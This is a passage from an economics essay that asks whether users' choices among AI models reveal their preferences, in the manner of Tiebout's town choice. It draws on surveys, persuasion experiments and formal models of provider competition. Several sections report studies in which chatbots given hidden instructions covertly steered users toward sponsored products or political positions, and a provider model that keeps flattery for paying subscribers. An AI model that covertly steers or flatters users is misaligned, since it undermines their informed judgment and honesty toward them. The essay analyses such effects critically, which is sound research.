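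Few towns could do any of this quickly. A town can raise a tax at its next budget, but it needs years to build a school, and it can't move its beach. House buyers can therefore expect much of what they pay for to last, and they pay less for differences they expect to disappear. Someone choosing an AI model has even less reason to pay for a disposition that the next version may not have.

Open-weight models are an exception. Someone who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro and runs it on their own hardware can keep the same model for as long as they like, because Moonshot cannot recall or replace it.

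## Whether AI users are as mobile and informed as Tiebout assumed

Tiebout assumed that residents could move freely, knew how towns differed, lived on dividends and had fixed preferences. AI users can leave a provider more easily than residents can leave a town. However, they know much less about the values of AI models than Tiebout assumed residents knew about towns, many use a model their employer chose, and talking to a model can change what they want.

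### Leaving a provider or using several

A household that moves to another town has to find a new home and usually give up the old one. An AI user can open a second account in minutes and keep the first, which economists call multi-homing.

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a survey of 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants, weighted to represent the AI-using public. Zou works for the company Profound. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58 percent, Google's Gemini for 25 percent and Claude for 7 percent. Four in five users had tried a second assistant, but only about 43 percent relied on different providers for different kinds of task, such as coding and personal advice.

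Another survey seems to show much more multi-homing. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) reports that 82.4 percent of respondents had used two or more AI models in the previous six months. This figure is based on the 170 people, out of 237, who gave complete answers. The researchers recruited mainly through Reddit forums on AI and technology, and about 80 percent of the respondents used AI chat almost every day.

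Most of the gap between 82 and 43 percent comes from what the researchers counted, though such keen users might also be expected to try more products. Awan and colleagues counted anyone who had used two AI models, and their 82 percent is close to Zou's four in five. They found an average of 2.83 products per person over six months, and Zou's usage figures add up to about 2.9 over one month. Zou's 43 percent is lower because it includes only people who named different main assistants for different tasks. Someone who puts every question to both ChatGPT and Gemini, but always relies mostly on ChatGPT, would not count.

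Multi-homing reveals some information that a move between towns does not. In Zou's survey, Claude was the main assistant for a third of coding tasks but the main assistant overall for only 7 percent of users. Someone who codes with Claude and asks ChatGPT for personal advice has shown that they want different things for the two tasks. But many accounts are free, so adding another may require giving up very little, and the choice is then weak evidence of how strong those preferences are.

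Several things still make it hard for people to switch AI models. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, lists chat history, personalization, and the work of connecting an AI model to a company's other software. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) adds a psychological obstacle. A person who has told an assistant about their relationships and how they cope with stress may not want to start again with one that knows nothing about them.

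These costs weaken what an observer can infer from a user who stays. In the invented market with AI models A and B, a user who picked A and had a capability weight of 5 must have had a strictness weight of 2.5 or less. Now suppose the user already has A, and leaving would cost them the equivalent of $10 a month. They will stay unless B is better by more than $10, so their staying shows only that

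8c + 3s − 20 ≥ 5c + 9s − 20 − 10.

With c equal to 5, the strictness weight could now be as high as about 4.2. Some users who want considerably more refusals than A provides will still stay with A.

Providers benefit from making it easier for their rivals' customers to switch. Sanglaji (2026), in *Make the switch*, announced a Google tool that imports memories and chat history from other AI apps into Gemini. Claude can also import saved context, which Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* describes as the main challenge in switching. These tools do less to help users who stay out of habit, or companies that have built software around one provider.

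People do leave when they have a strong enough reason. In late February 2026, Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract after refusing to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal hours later. According to Sensor Tower's *ChatGPT uninstalls surge amidst deal with US Department of War* (2026), American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295 percent in a day. Claude soon overtook ChatGPT in American downloads.

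The percentage doesn't show how many people left, because someone who deletes an app can keep the account. In Zou's June survey, ChatGPT was still the main assistant for eight times as many users as Claude. The episode also reveals little about the values people want in an AI model, because users were reacting to a company's decision and not to a change in ChatGPT's behavior. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) notes that OpenAI's deal even included limits similar to the ones Anthropic had asked for.

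Customers, especially businesses, can also switch models to save money. Taboga reports that the startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can easily switch between AI models, closed models from four leading American companies fell from 62 percent of usage in January 2026 to 23 percent in July. Usage of those models still grew, but total usage on the marketplace grew much faster.

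Tiebout's assumption of free movement therefore holds well when people try another provider, but less well when they give up one they rely on. AI users are still far more mobile than house buyers.

### What users can learn about a model's values

Before choosing an AI model, a user can see its price and look up its capability scores. Its values are harder to judge in advance. The user can read the provider's published guidelines, but still has to trust that training made the model follow them.

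People learn more about some of an AI model's values than others by using it. When Awan and colleagues asked what frustrated people about AI models, 38 of 170 answers mentioned made-up facts or citations and 26 mentioned censorship, such as refusals of harmless requests. Only five mentioned sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users when it should correct them. Users can easily tell when a model refuses a request, but they may mistake flattery for a good answer.

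Refusals also seem to influence some people's choice of AI model. Grok's users rated its content policy as their most important reason for adopting it, at 3.69 on a five-point scale, higher than any other model's users rated content policy. Only 26 Grok users answered, so the exact score means little, but the result fits the idea that people can choose based on a value they can see.

Political slant is much harder to see. A user who asks about rent control gets one answer, and would need to know the subject already to notice that the best argument for one side was missing. To find a pattern, the user would have to ask several AI models many questions on different topics. Few people have reason to do this, and a new version of a model may make their findings out of date.

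Experiments on advertising suggest that people also miss deliberate steering. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* reports a 2026 experiment with chatbots that promoted sponsored products. Only 22.3 percent of people reported noticing any bias when the chatbot tried to persuade them, and 14.6 percent did when it had instructions to hide its intentions. The main difficulty was noticing the bias, since those who did could often say which products the chatbot had promoted.

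Zou's figures on trust are more hopeful. Among people who had heard of Claude but didn't use it, 41 percent ranked it among the three assistants they trusted most, compared with 76 percent of its users. The gap for ChatGPT was smaller, at 24 points, because 54 percent of non-users already trusted it. Zou concludes that the less famous providers have to earn trust through use. If so, people learn something important about an AI model after they choose it and could use it in their next choice.

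But the same gap could appear even if nobody learned anything from using Claude. Zou's figures imply that about 43 of every 100 people who had heard of Claude had used it in the past month. Suppose 56 of those 100 trusted Claude before trying it. If 33 of the 56 then used it, along with 10 of the 44 who did not trust it, 77 percent of users and 40 percent of non-users would trust Claude. These are almost exactly the percentages in the survey, but in this example the gap exists only because people who already trusted Claude were more likely to use it. Zou acknowledges that a survey taken at one time can't separate the two explanations.

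Trust is also different from knowledge. About 60 percent of Zou's respondents did not know whether their assistant's provider trained AI models on their conversations, although more than 80 percent said they were concerned about how their data was used. Users can look up a provider's training policy. They are unlikely to know more about political slant, which they can't look up.

Tiebout's assumption that people know how the options differ is therefore reasonable for price, partly true for refusals and mostly false for political slant. A user's choice of a lenient AI model is some evidence that they prefer leniency, but the political slant of the model they use is very little evidence that they prefer that slant.

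### When an employer chooses

Tiebout assumed that jobs did not limit where residents could live, but many AI users have an employer or school that chooses and pays for their provider. Zou asked the users of each product whether they had a paid plan and who had bought it.

| Product | Users on a plan they bought | Users on a plan from work or school | Share of paid plans that are personal |
|---|---|---|---|
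| ChatGPT | 25% | 7% | 79% |
| Claude | 23% | 11% | 67% |
| Gemini | 12% | 6% | 66% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 8% | 20% | 28% |

A paid Copilot plan is thus usually evidence of what an employer or school wanted. The organization may have chosen Copilot because it already used Microsoft's office software, and may never have considered how Copilot answers moral questions. The problem is much smaller for ChatGPT, because about two-thirds of its users have no paid plan and most of the rest bought their own.

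Large employers can choose AI models for many people at once. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (Costa, 2026) describes a portal that the bank JPMorgan built for more than 200,000 employees, designed to let the bank use models from different companies. Morgan Stanley instead chose a close partnership with OpenAI alone. In August 2025, the American government agreed to make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini available to federal agencies for $1 or less per agency. At that price, the fact that an agency adopts a model shows almost nothing about how much it would pay for it.

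Large companies often license models from several providers. Costa cites a survey in which 81 percent of large companies were using or testing AI models from at least three families, and another in which only 11 percent of teams had changed providers in a year. These surveys were published by investors in OpenAI and Anthropic, who had a stake in the results. If the figures are roughly right, companies tend to add providers without dropping the ones they have. An employee may then have some choice of model at work, but only among those the company selected for reasons such as security, price and legal terms.

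Some employees bypass their employer's choice of AI tools. Costa cites an estimate that 69 percent of organizations suspect, or have evidence, that staff use public AI tools the organization prohibits. In one company, employees had put $120,000 a year of AI spending on their own cards. An employee who seeks out another tool shows a stronger preference than one who opens Copilot because it is already on the computer, but may have wanted better code, a familiar app or fewer refusals.

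An assistant that comes installed on a phone or other device has a milder version of the same effect. The owner can download another, but the installed one takes no effort. In Zou's survey, 77 percent of users had used Gemini in the past month, but only a third as many made it their main assistant.

An AI user is still freer than a resident with a job, who cannot live near work during the day and in a preferred town in the evening. Someone who uses Copilot at the office can use Claude at home. Tiebout's assumption of mobility fails for accounts that someone else chose. An observer can avoid much of this problem by excluding those accounts, but that also removes a lot of evidence about what people want at work, where they may care about different values.

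### Whether AI models change what people want

Tiebout's theory requires fixed preferences, because a choice can reveal a preference only if it existed beforehand. AI models fit this assumption poorly, because people ask them for information and advice about the questions on which their values differ, and the answers could change their preferences.

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, tested how far a slanted AI model could sway people's political decisions. They recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats and randomly assigned each to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They created the slant by adding hidden instructions to each message, and did not tell participants about it until the end.

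In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the AI model for at least three exchanges, and made a final decision. Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised spending on veterans by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal version raised education by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6. Each change differed significantly from that of participants of the same party who talked to the neutral version.

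People who noticed the slant shifted about as much as people who did not. Those who said they knew more about AI shifted slightly less. The researchers measured the final budgets immediately after the conversation, so the experiment does not show whether the changes lasted. The participants also had little at stake in an imaginary city's budget. Still, a few messages were enough to shift people against their own party's usual position.

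A chatbot can have this effect without arguing with anyone. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, describes two experiments with 2,582 people who wrote about subjects such as the death penalty. Some of them had an assistant that suggested slanted ways to finish their sentences, and those participants' attitudes moved toward the assistant's position. Most of them thought the suggestions were balanced, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, and warning them about the bias did not help.

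Warnings have worked better in conversations. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one view that most economists reject, such as that rent control has the benefits its supporters expect. Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT had learned from data skewed toward the opposing party. The strongest version also showed a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, then tried over three rounds to talk participants out of their view.

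Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken view fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning it fell by 0.86, so the warning reduced persuasion by 28 percent. The warning also reduced the share of people who completely abandoned their original view from 34.4 to 22.1 percent. Participants who saw the warning stayed engaged, writing more and arguing back more.

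A warning can work without mentioning a party. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told participants that people can instruct AI models to persuade and that the answers may be selective. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warnings cut how much the AI changed people's views by about 48 percent. One drawback is that DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning made people more resistant to arguments that most economists consider correct.

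### Why satisfied users prove little

Suppose 1,000 people with no firm political views each toss a coin to choose between two AI models that are identical except that one leans left and the other leans right. Over the next year, 80 percent of each model's users come to share its political slant. An observer who sees only the end result will find that 800 of the 1,000 use a model that matches their politics, and may conclude that they sorted themselves well.

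But these people were assigned to their models by the coin, and most would now prefer the other model if it had landed the other way. Their satisfaction can't show that either slant was right for them, because either model would have produced satisfied users. Everyone in this example can switch freely and may know exactly how the models differ, so better import tools and clearer labels would not solve the problem.

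*When the Market Eats Itself*, a Polimetrics essay that applies Tiebout's theory to churches, makes the same argument about religion. Most believers grew up in their faith, which shaped their idea of what a good religion offers. The essay argues that they may have adapted to the only option they knew, so their contentment doesn't show that the church suits them.

Something milder may already happen with AI. Awan and colleagues found that people whose first AI model was ChatGPT rated it 4.16 out of 5 on average, while people who came to it from another product rated it 2.82. Perhaps people who started with ChatGPT learned from it what to expect from an assistant. Those who disliked it may also have left before the survey, leaving mostly satisfied users to answer.

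One reply to this worry is that outside influences shape everyone's preferences. Parents, teachers and newspapers influence people's politics, and living in a town can change what someone wants from local government. If outside influence disqualified a choice, no choice would count as evidence. It seems more sensible to ask whether people changed their minds for reasons they would accept if they understood what had happened. Someone who drops a belief about rent control after learning how it affects construction can still choose. Fisher and colleagues' hidden instructions are different, because the people they influenced might not accept that influence if they knew about it.

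*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tried to measure this difference by comparing the influence of AI models with that of deliberative polls. These polls survey a random sample of citizens on an issue, then survey them again after they have read balanced material, questioned experts and discussed the issue. In the study, 4,088 Americans each talked with one of six leading AI models, none of them instructed to persuade. Most participants discussed policies from earlier deliberative polls, while a control group discussed travel.

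About 44 percent of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. Average opinion tended to move in the same direction as in the deliberative polls, which suggests that people were responding at least partly to information and arguments. The travel group showed no such pattern. Unlike the polls, however, the AI conversations did not bring Republicans and Democrats closer together.

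The six AI models also had very similar effects, so a user's views would have moved in much the same way with any of them. This makes a choice between the six easier to interpret, because the coin-toss problem arises only when different models pull people in different directions. But if all the leading models push opinion the same way, we can't tell from choices among them whether people would have wanted that push. The effects also came from single conversations of about ten minutes, and using the same assistant for years could have a different effect.

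Users can also resist a chatbot's influence. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) found that chatbots could steer people by appealing to particular values, but some people whose values differed moved the other way. Most adults also formed their party loyalties long before they had an AI assistant, so the Republicans who preferred Grok in the experiment that Törnberg and colleagues drew on probably hadn't learned their politics from it. Earlier loyalties will protect people less if they grow up asking an AI model about politics.

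Even people with settled views do not always have one clear preference. *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, an essay in the newsletter Free Systems, describes research in which Democrats preferred left-leaning answers to right-leaning ones and Republicans preferred the reverse, but both groups liked neutral answers best. The essay suggests that people may still enjoy a personalized chatbot that agrees with them. If so, they may choose differently during a conversation than they would after thinking about it, and an observer has to decide which choice counts as their preference.

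Tiebout's assumption that people have settled preferences is most plausible for attributes such as price and speed, which users can judge without the AI model's help. It is least plausible where users have no firm opinion and ask the model to help them form one. Anyone who wants to infer people's political preferences from their choice of AI model should therefore record their political views before they start using it, and check whether those views predict the choice.

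## Whether AI providers compete as Tiebout's towns do

Even well-informed users with settled preferences can choose only from what providers offer. Tiebout's remaining assumptions concern the number of towns, their size and aims, and the spillovers between them. AI providers have stronger reasons to please their customers than most mayors have to please residents, but they have no best size, and their models affect many people who never chose them.

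### Many AI models, few at the frontier

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied how businesses use AI models through OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. During 2025, the number of AI models that had ever appeared on OpenRouter rose from 253 to 651, and the number of developers from 43 to 85. Open-weight models accounted for most of the growth. Only 10 of the 85 developers specialized in closed models, and that number had not changed since April.

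The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, also found few developers at the top. Its *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. But only eight offered the best performance available at some price, up from two developers three years earlier. The OECD calls the market "highly oligopolistic", meaning that a few firms dominate it, and attributes this to the high cost of entry.

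Those few firms still have to compete. According to the OECD, a developer's place at the frontier lasts only a few months. The ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had about 60 percent of usage, and none had existed in February. Demirer and colleagues also found that the price of a model as capable as GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years.

Open-weight models cost roughly 90 percent less than closed ones with similar capability scores, but they had only about a quarter of OpenRouter's usage in December 2025. Customers were evidently paying for something the scores don't measure, perhaps better support, privacy, a familiar brand or a skill the tests don't cover. The usage figures alone aren't enough to tell whether model values played any part. Since then, the leading American companies' closed models have lost much of their share of OpenRouter's usage.

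A menu of 651 AI models offers more options than the 243 required in the earlier example of five questions. But developers don't divide the possible combinations of values among themselves, and their AI models can differ in price and capability while giving much the same answers. On the World Values Survey, for example, most leaned toward self-expression. A user who insists on frontier capability has to accept the values that one of about eight developers chose.

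People who need less capability have more choice. On the scale that Demirer and colleagues used, the best AI model in December 2025 scored above 0.7, but about 90 percent of usage went to models that scored 0.6 or less. Programmers used much more capable models than people who wanted translations or trivia did. No AI model led in every kind of work.

Individual firms nevertheless tend to rely on one AI model. In the Azure data, the share of firms that used more than one rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to 50 percent in mid-2025, but most of these firms still gave over 90 percent of their usage to a single model. Demirer and colleagues think the firms were mainly experimenting with the others. OpenAI made nearly all the widely used models on Azure at the time, so firms with a wider choice of models may behave differently. On OpenRouter, new versions of Anthropic's Sonnet took usage mainly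 from older versions of Sonnet. Many customers apparently stay with a developer and accept whatever values its next model has.

Tiebout's assumption of many options therefore holds well for the number of AI models but much less well for the variety of their values, especially among the most capable models.

### A minimum size in place of a best size

In Tiebout's theory, crowding helps create variety, because once the beach town is full, the people it turns away need another town like it. An AI provider rarely has to turn anyone away. Training a model, like putting on the town's fireworks show, costs the same however many people benefit, but answering users' questions is more like garbage collection, because each additional user adds to the cost.

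Suppose a provider spends $2.4 billion a year developing an AI model. It charges each subscriber $20 a month and spends $10 a month serving them. Each subscriber therefore contributes $120 a year toward development, so the provider needs 20 million subscribers to break even. Its yearly cost per subscriber is $240 at that size and $144 with 100 million subscribers. The cost keeps falling as the provider adds subscribers, so there is no size at which it should stop growing.

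The provider has a minimum size instead. If the market has 200 million subscribers at that price, it can support at most ten such providers, however many combinations of values people want. Five million people with unusual tastes would each have to pay $50 a month to support a provider of their own.

This helps users, since nobody has to settle for a second choice because the first is full. But it also leaves no overflow of users to support a second model of the same kind. In Tiebout's theory, a popular kind of town has several copies that compete with one another, whereas most closed AI models on OpenRouter are each available from only one company. Open-weight models are closer to Tiebout's towns. Demirer and colleagues found 14 that were each hosted by at least ten companies. However, those companies compete on price and speed, and a user who dislikes a model's values will usually find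 the same values at every host.

An AI model may even improve as its provider gains users, because the provider can learn from their data. The OECD lists this among the reasons that early leaders could become hard to displace. But a growing provider that lacks enough chips may have to slow its service or limit use. Unlike a town with a fixed amount of beach, the provider can relieve this kind of crowding by buying more chips.

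A new set of values may need far fewer subscribers to support it than a new AI model does. A provider can keep the same base model and change mainly the post-training, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. If that costs a small fraction of what the base model cost, a variant could be supported by far fewer than 20 million subscribers. Fixed costs explain the small number of frontier developers better than they explain the small number of sets of values each developer offers.

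### Profit from the users who pay

Unlike the mayors Caplan complained about, an AI provider profits from pleasing people. If a better refusal policy attracts 100,000 subscribers who each pay $20 a month and cost $10 a month to serve, the provider earns another $1 million a month. So it has a stronger reason than most mayors to find out what people want.

The same incentive gives a provider little reason to please people who don't pay. Suppose it has 900 free users and 100 subscribers who pay $20 a month. Making its AI model less flattering would be worth $5 a month to each free user. The subscribers enjoy the flattery, so each would be $3 a month worse off, and ten would leave. Each month, the free users would gain $4,500 and the subscribers would lose at most $300, but the provider would lose $200 in subscriptions, so it keeps the flattery. A mayor who needed votes would probably side with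 the free users, because they outnumber the subscribers.

Most ChatGPT users are on the free plan, according to Zou's survey. A provider may still care about them because some will subscribe later, or because advertisers will pay to reach them. A provider that sells advertising also has to please the advertisers, who may want an assistant that recommends their products.

Among paying customers, a provider has the most reason to please those who spend heavily. Programming accounted for nearly half of recent usage on OpenRouter, though technology firms are overrepresented there. A provider seeking their business has a strong incentive to improve how its AI model writes code and a weak one to improve how it discusses abortion. The profit motive therefore resolves Caplan's complaint for the attributes that paying customers notice and care about, but does much less for the rest.

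### Effects on people who never chose

AI models often have spillovers. An employer may screen job applicants with a model the applicants didn't choose. When Moonshot limited the hacking skill of Kimi K3.1 Pro, many of the people it protected owned software that an attacker might otherwise have broken into, and most of these owners have probably never used Kimi.

Suppose a lenient AI model is worth $2 a month more to each of its million users than a strict one, but its misuse costs other people $5 million a month. The users choose the lenient model because they gain $2 million a month, even though the net loss to everyone is $3 million. A resident who dislikes their town's policing can move, but people harmed by someone else's use of an AI model can't escape it by switching providers. A job applicant who changes their own subscription, for example, is still subject to the employer's model.

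Users who care about outsiders face a version of the free-rider problem. Suppose each of the million users would pay $4 a month to end the misuse and would give up only $2 a month by switching to the strict model. They would all be better off if everyone switched. But a user who switches alone prevents almost none of the harm, so all of them may stay with the lenient model. An observer would conclude that they preferred leniency to safety, even though they would all have agreed to a rule that made everyone switch.

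Tiebout wanted mobility to solve this problem. Of his assumptions about towns, the one that fits AI providers worst is that a town's services don't affect outsiders. He allowed for larger governing bodies where these spillovers are large, which supports common rules for AI models whose values can seriously harm outsiders.

### Providers with aims of their own

A provider may also want to influence what its users do. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and their collaborators have written two papers on whether competition can protect users from this. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who consults AI models built or sponsored by drug companies. Each company wants the patient to get the best treatment, other things being equal, but it also wants to sell its own drug.

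They call their main condition "market alignment". Let u(a, y) be the user's utility from taking action a when the facts are y, and let U₁ to Uₖ be the utilities of k providers. The condition holds if there are weights w₁ to wₖ, none of them negative and all adding up to 1, and a constant c such that

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and every possible set of facts. In words, some weighted mix of what the providers want comes within ε of what the user wants. No single provider has to be close.

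Suppose, with invented numbers, that the doctor can prescribe drug X, drug Y or neither, and that everyone measures utility in points from 0 to 100. Each provider shares the doctor's goals but adds or subtracts points for certain choices. The maker of X adds 30 points for X and subtracts 10 for Y. The maker of Y does the reverse. An insurer, which wants to save money, subtracts 20 for either drug. The diagram places each provider according to these adjustments, with the doctor (D) at zero.

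```
               extra points for Y
                        |
        maker of Y *    |
                        |
                        |
        ----------------D------------------ extra points for X
                        |              * maker of X
      insurer *         |
```

The weighted mixes of the three providers fill the triangle between them, called their convex hull, and the doctor is inside it. With equal weights, the extra points for X come to (30 − 10 − 20) ÷ 3 = 0. Those for Y also come to 0, so ε is zero.

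If the insurer leaves the market, the only possible mixes lie on the line between the two drug makers, and the doctor's utility is not on that line. An equal mix cancels out the makers' disagreement about which drug to prescribe, but both want the doctor to prescribe something, so the mix still favors each drug by 10 points over no drug. Setting c at −5 splits this difference, so no mix can come closer than 5 points to the doctor's utility.

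Collina and colleagues prove that when providers compete, a user who tries them all and then picks the most helpful one gets at least what a perfectly aligned provider would have given, minus 2ε. The doctor therefore loses nothing with all three providers and loses at most 10 points with only the drug makers.

To see why, suppose the three providers had settled on advice that left the doctor 12 points worse off than the best possible advice. Any of them could win the doctor over by offering the best advice. The doctor's utility is the average of theirs, so if the doctor gains 12 points, the providers gain 12 on average and at least one must gain. That provider will switch, so the bad advice can't last. If the two drug makers are the only providers, both may gain from a little overprescribing, and then neither has a reason to stop.

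Some evidence suggests that a mix of AI models can come much closer to a person's views than any one model does. Collina and colleagues wrote 100 variations of an instruction to judge moral scenarios and treated each as a separate provider. The best weighted mix had about 52 percent less squared error than the best single variation. When they used average human ratings of films instead of moral judgments, the reduction was over 70 percent. Mixes of nine AI models also matched people's answers to opinion surveys better than any one of the nine. These tests support the condition, but they don't show how companies would behave, because nobody in them was competing for users.

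The result depends on providers having different biases. If every provider leans the same way, so does every mix of them, and adding another provider with the same bias doesn't help. The six leading AI models in *DeliberationBench* moved people's opinions in very similar ways, so competition among them may do little to correct any bias they share.

The proof also requires users who can tell which provider serves them best, and most users can't even see an AI model's political slant. The providers in the proof are also unusual, because they care about what the doctor prescribes no matter who gave the advice, and don't value winning a customer for its own sake.

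### One policy for everyone

The doctor was the only user in that market. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina and colleagues add users who want different things. They compare providers that can treat each user differently, as a chatbot that remembers its users can, with providers that must use one policy for everyone, as with an open-weight model that anyone can download.

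Their central example has two providers and two users. In a version with invented amounts, Maya and Tom can each pick one of 20 investment funds or keep their money in the bank, and only the providers know which fund is best. The best fund is worth $100, the bank $10, and a blind guess $5 on average. Without advice, both users keep their money in the bank.

Provider 1 earns $1 if Maya picks the right fund and $3 if Tom stays out. Provider 2 earns $1 if Tom picks the right fund and $3 if Maya stays out. If each provider has only one policy, both may keep quiet and earn $3 each. A provider that revealed the answer would reveal it to both Maya and Tom, and would earn $1 instead. When both providers keep quiet, Maya and Tom get $10 each, when they could have had $100 each.

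Personalization changes this, because provider 1 can advise Maya without advising Tom.

| Who gives advice | Provider 1 earns | Provider 2 earns |
|---|---|---|
| Neither provider | $3 | $3 |
| Provider 1 advises Maya | $4 | $0 |
| Provider 2 advises Tom | $0 | $4 |
| Each advises its own user | $1 | $1 |

Each provider earns more by advising its own user, whatever the other provider does. So both advise, and both earn less than if neither had, while Maya and Tom get $100 each. Collina and colleagues prove that personalization protects users in general if each provider's interests separate into one part per user and, for each user, some mix of the providers' parts for that user comes close to what the user wants.

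A single policy can work. If both providers were already revealing the answer to everyone, neither could hide it by withholding it alone, so that outcome is stable too. A single policy also works if each provider's own utility is a mix of its users' utilities and the provider can reveal all it knows. This condition is stronger, and the AI models fitted it less well in tests on survey data, with errors roughly 30 to 40 percent larger.

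These results are only analogous to Bewley's results on anonymous terms. Bewley's towns can't observe people's tastes, whereas the providers in this example know exactly what Maya and Tom want and charge nothing. Their single policy fails because each provider would rather keep one of the users ignorant.

The analogy also fails because residents may gain by hiding how much they value a park, while a user who tells an assistant what they want usually gets more useful answers. Collina and colleagues show that, under the stronger condition, a provider can ask users which type they are and use the best policy for that type, and users have no reason to lie. This is similar to the town that sells full and weekend passes, since anyone may choose either.

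A shared policy can also create spillovers between users. In another of the paper's examples, a single provider gives one user full information, which is worth 1 to that user, compared with ⅔ for staying out. A second user with the same tastes then arrives, but the provider would strongly prefer the second user to stay out, so it stops informing anybody. The first user's utility falls to ⅔. With personalization, the first user would have kept the original guarantee.

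Personalization makes a user's choice of provider harder to interpret, though. If Maya and Tom use the same assistant and it treats them differently, their shared choice doesn't mean they want the same values.

### When providers converge on the largest group

Other formal results are less favorable to competition. Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues show that better technology can leave users worse off when providers compete for market share (*Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition*, 2023). In their example, three providers answer a yes-or-no question for each user, and "yes" is right for 60 percent of users. At first the providers can't tell users apart. Two of them say yes to everyone. The third says no, because it wins the 40 percent of users for whom "no" is right and would win only a third of users by copying the others, so every user can find a provider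 with the right answer.

Better data then let the providers divide users into two equal groups. "Yes" is right for 40 percent of one group and 80 percent of the other. A provider with no competitors would now be wrong for 30 percent of users instead of 40. But with three competitors, all of them say "yes" to the second group, because a provider that switched to "no" would win only the 20 percent who need that answer, which is less than the third of the group it gets by saying "yes". As a result, 10 percent of all users can't get the right answer from any provider.

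The harm in this example comes from providers becoming good enough to agree with one another, not from competition, since a single provider would still have failed 30 percent of users. In the simple version of the model, if providers can't tell a minority apart from the majority, none of them serves it when its share of users is below 1/m, where m is the number of providers. With eight providers, the threshold is 12.5 percent. If this carried over to values, frontier providers could all neglect a taste held by 10 percent of users, though a minority willing to pay more would have a better chance of being served.

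Adding an AI model to the menu can also reduce welfare. *Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) studies platforms that, like the design company Canva, choose AI models from a common pool and offer them to users. Its example has two platforms and two equally large groups of users.

| AI model | Quality for group A | Quality for group B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
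| Model 2 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Model 3 (new) | 0.91 | 0.77 |

Before model 3 exists, one platform offers model 1 and wins group A, and the other offers model 2 and wins group B. Users get an average quality of 0.85. Each platform's payoff is its share of users multiplied by the quality they get. When model 3 arrives, the first platform adopts it. The second could keep group B with model 2, but it adopts model 3 too and takes half of each group, because this raises its payoff from 0.40 to 0.42. Average quality falls to 0.84, because group B loses 0.03 and group A gains only 0.01.

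That loss is small, and the example shows only that a longer menu can hurt, not that it usually does. Wei and colleagues also find conditions under which a new platform never reduces welfare. But their model gives reason to doubt that competition will produce variety when one group is much larger than the rest. If an AI model's lead with the largest group is at least as big as any quality difference in the other groups, and the largest group makes up two-thirds of users, then every platform offering that model is a stable outcome.

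### Staying on the worse platform

People can also stay with a worse option because everyone else is there. *Tiebout Meets Schelling Online* (Lynham and Neary, 2023) combines Tiebout's theory with the economist Thomas Schelling's work on segregation. In its model, two groups choose between two online platforms. Everyone agrees that one platform is better, and neither fills up. People enjoy being with members of their own group and dislike sharing a platform with the other group.

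Suppose there are two groups of 101 people. Each person gains 0.6 from every other member of their own group who shares their platform if it is the better one, or 0.4 if it is the worse one, and loses 0.3 for every member of the other group there. If everyone is on the worse platform, each person's utility is (100 × 0.4) − (101 × 0.3) = 9.7. Anyone who moved alone to the better platform would find it empty and get zero, so nobody moves. If they all moved together, each would get 29.7.

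The groups can also separate, with one on the worse platform. Its members get 40 each, and a member who left would lose their friends and join 101 people they dislike. Lynham and Neary find that this kind of separation is always stable in their model. An observer who saw a whole group on the worse platform might conclude that its members liked the platform's features, even though they agree that the other platform is better.

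This mechanism depends on users sharing a space, and most AI users don't share one. Someone who talks to an assistant alone gets the full benefit of a better one even if nobody else switches. Exceptions include colleagues who work with an assistant in a shared project and people who use an assistant built into a social network. An AI model that improves with its users' data also gives people some reason to stay where others are. But AI users generally have less reason than members of a social network to stay because others do, so their choices are easier to interpret.

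The results about converging providers and single policies hold even when users don't share a space. Group B's members never meet group A's, but they still lose model 2 because of what group A wants. An observer who sees group B using model 3 can't infer that model 3 suits them best, because no platform offers model 2 anymore.

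## Studies that separate values from capability and price

Sales can't show who would have chosen an AI model that no platform offers. Researchers can address this by building their own menu of options, or by finding cases where chance decides which answer a user gets. Several have estimated how users react to individual parts of the AI bundle, though many of those parts are not the model's values.

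### Blind votes on LMArena

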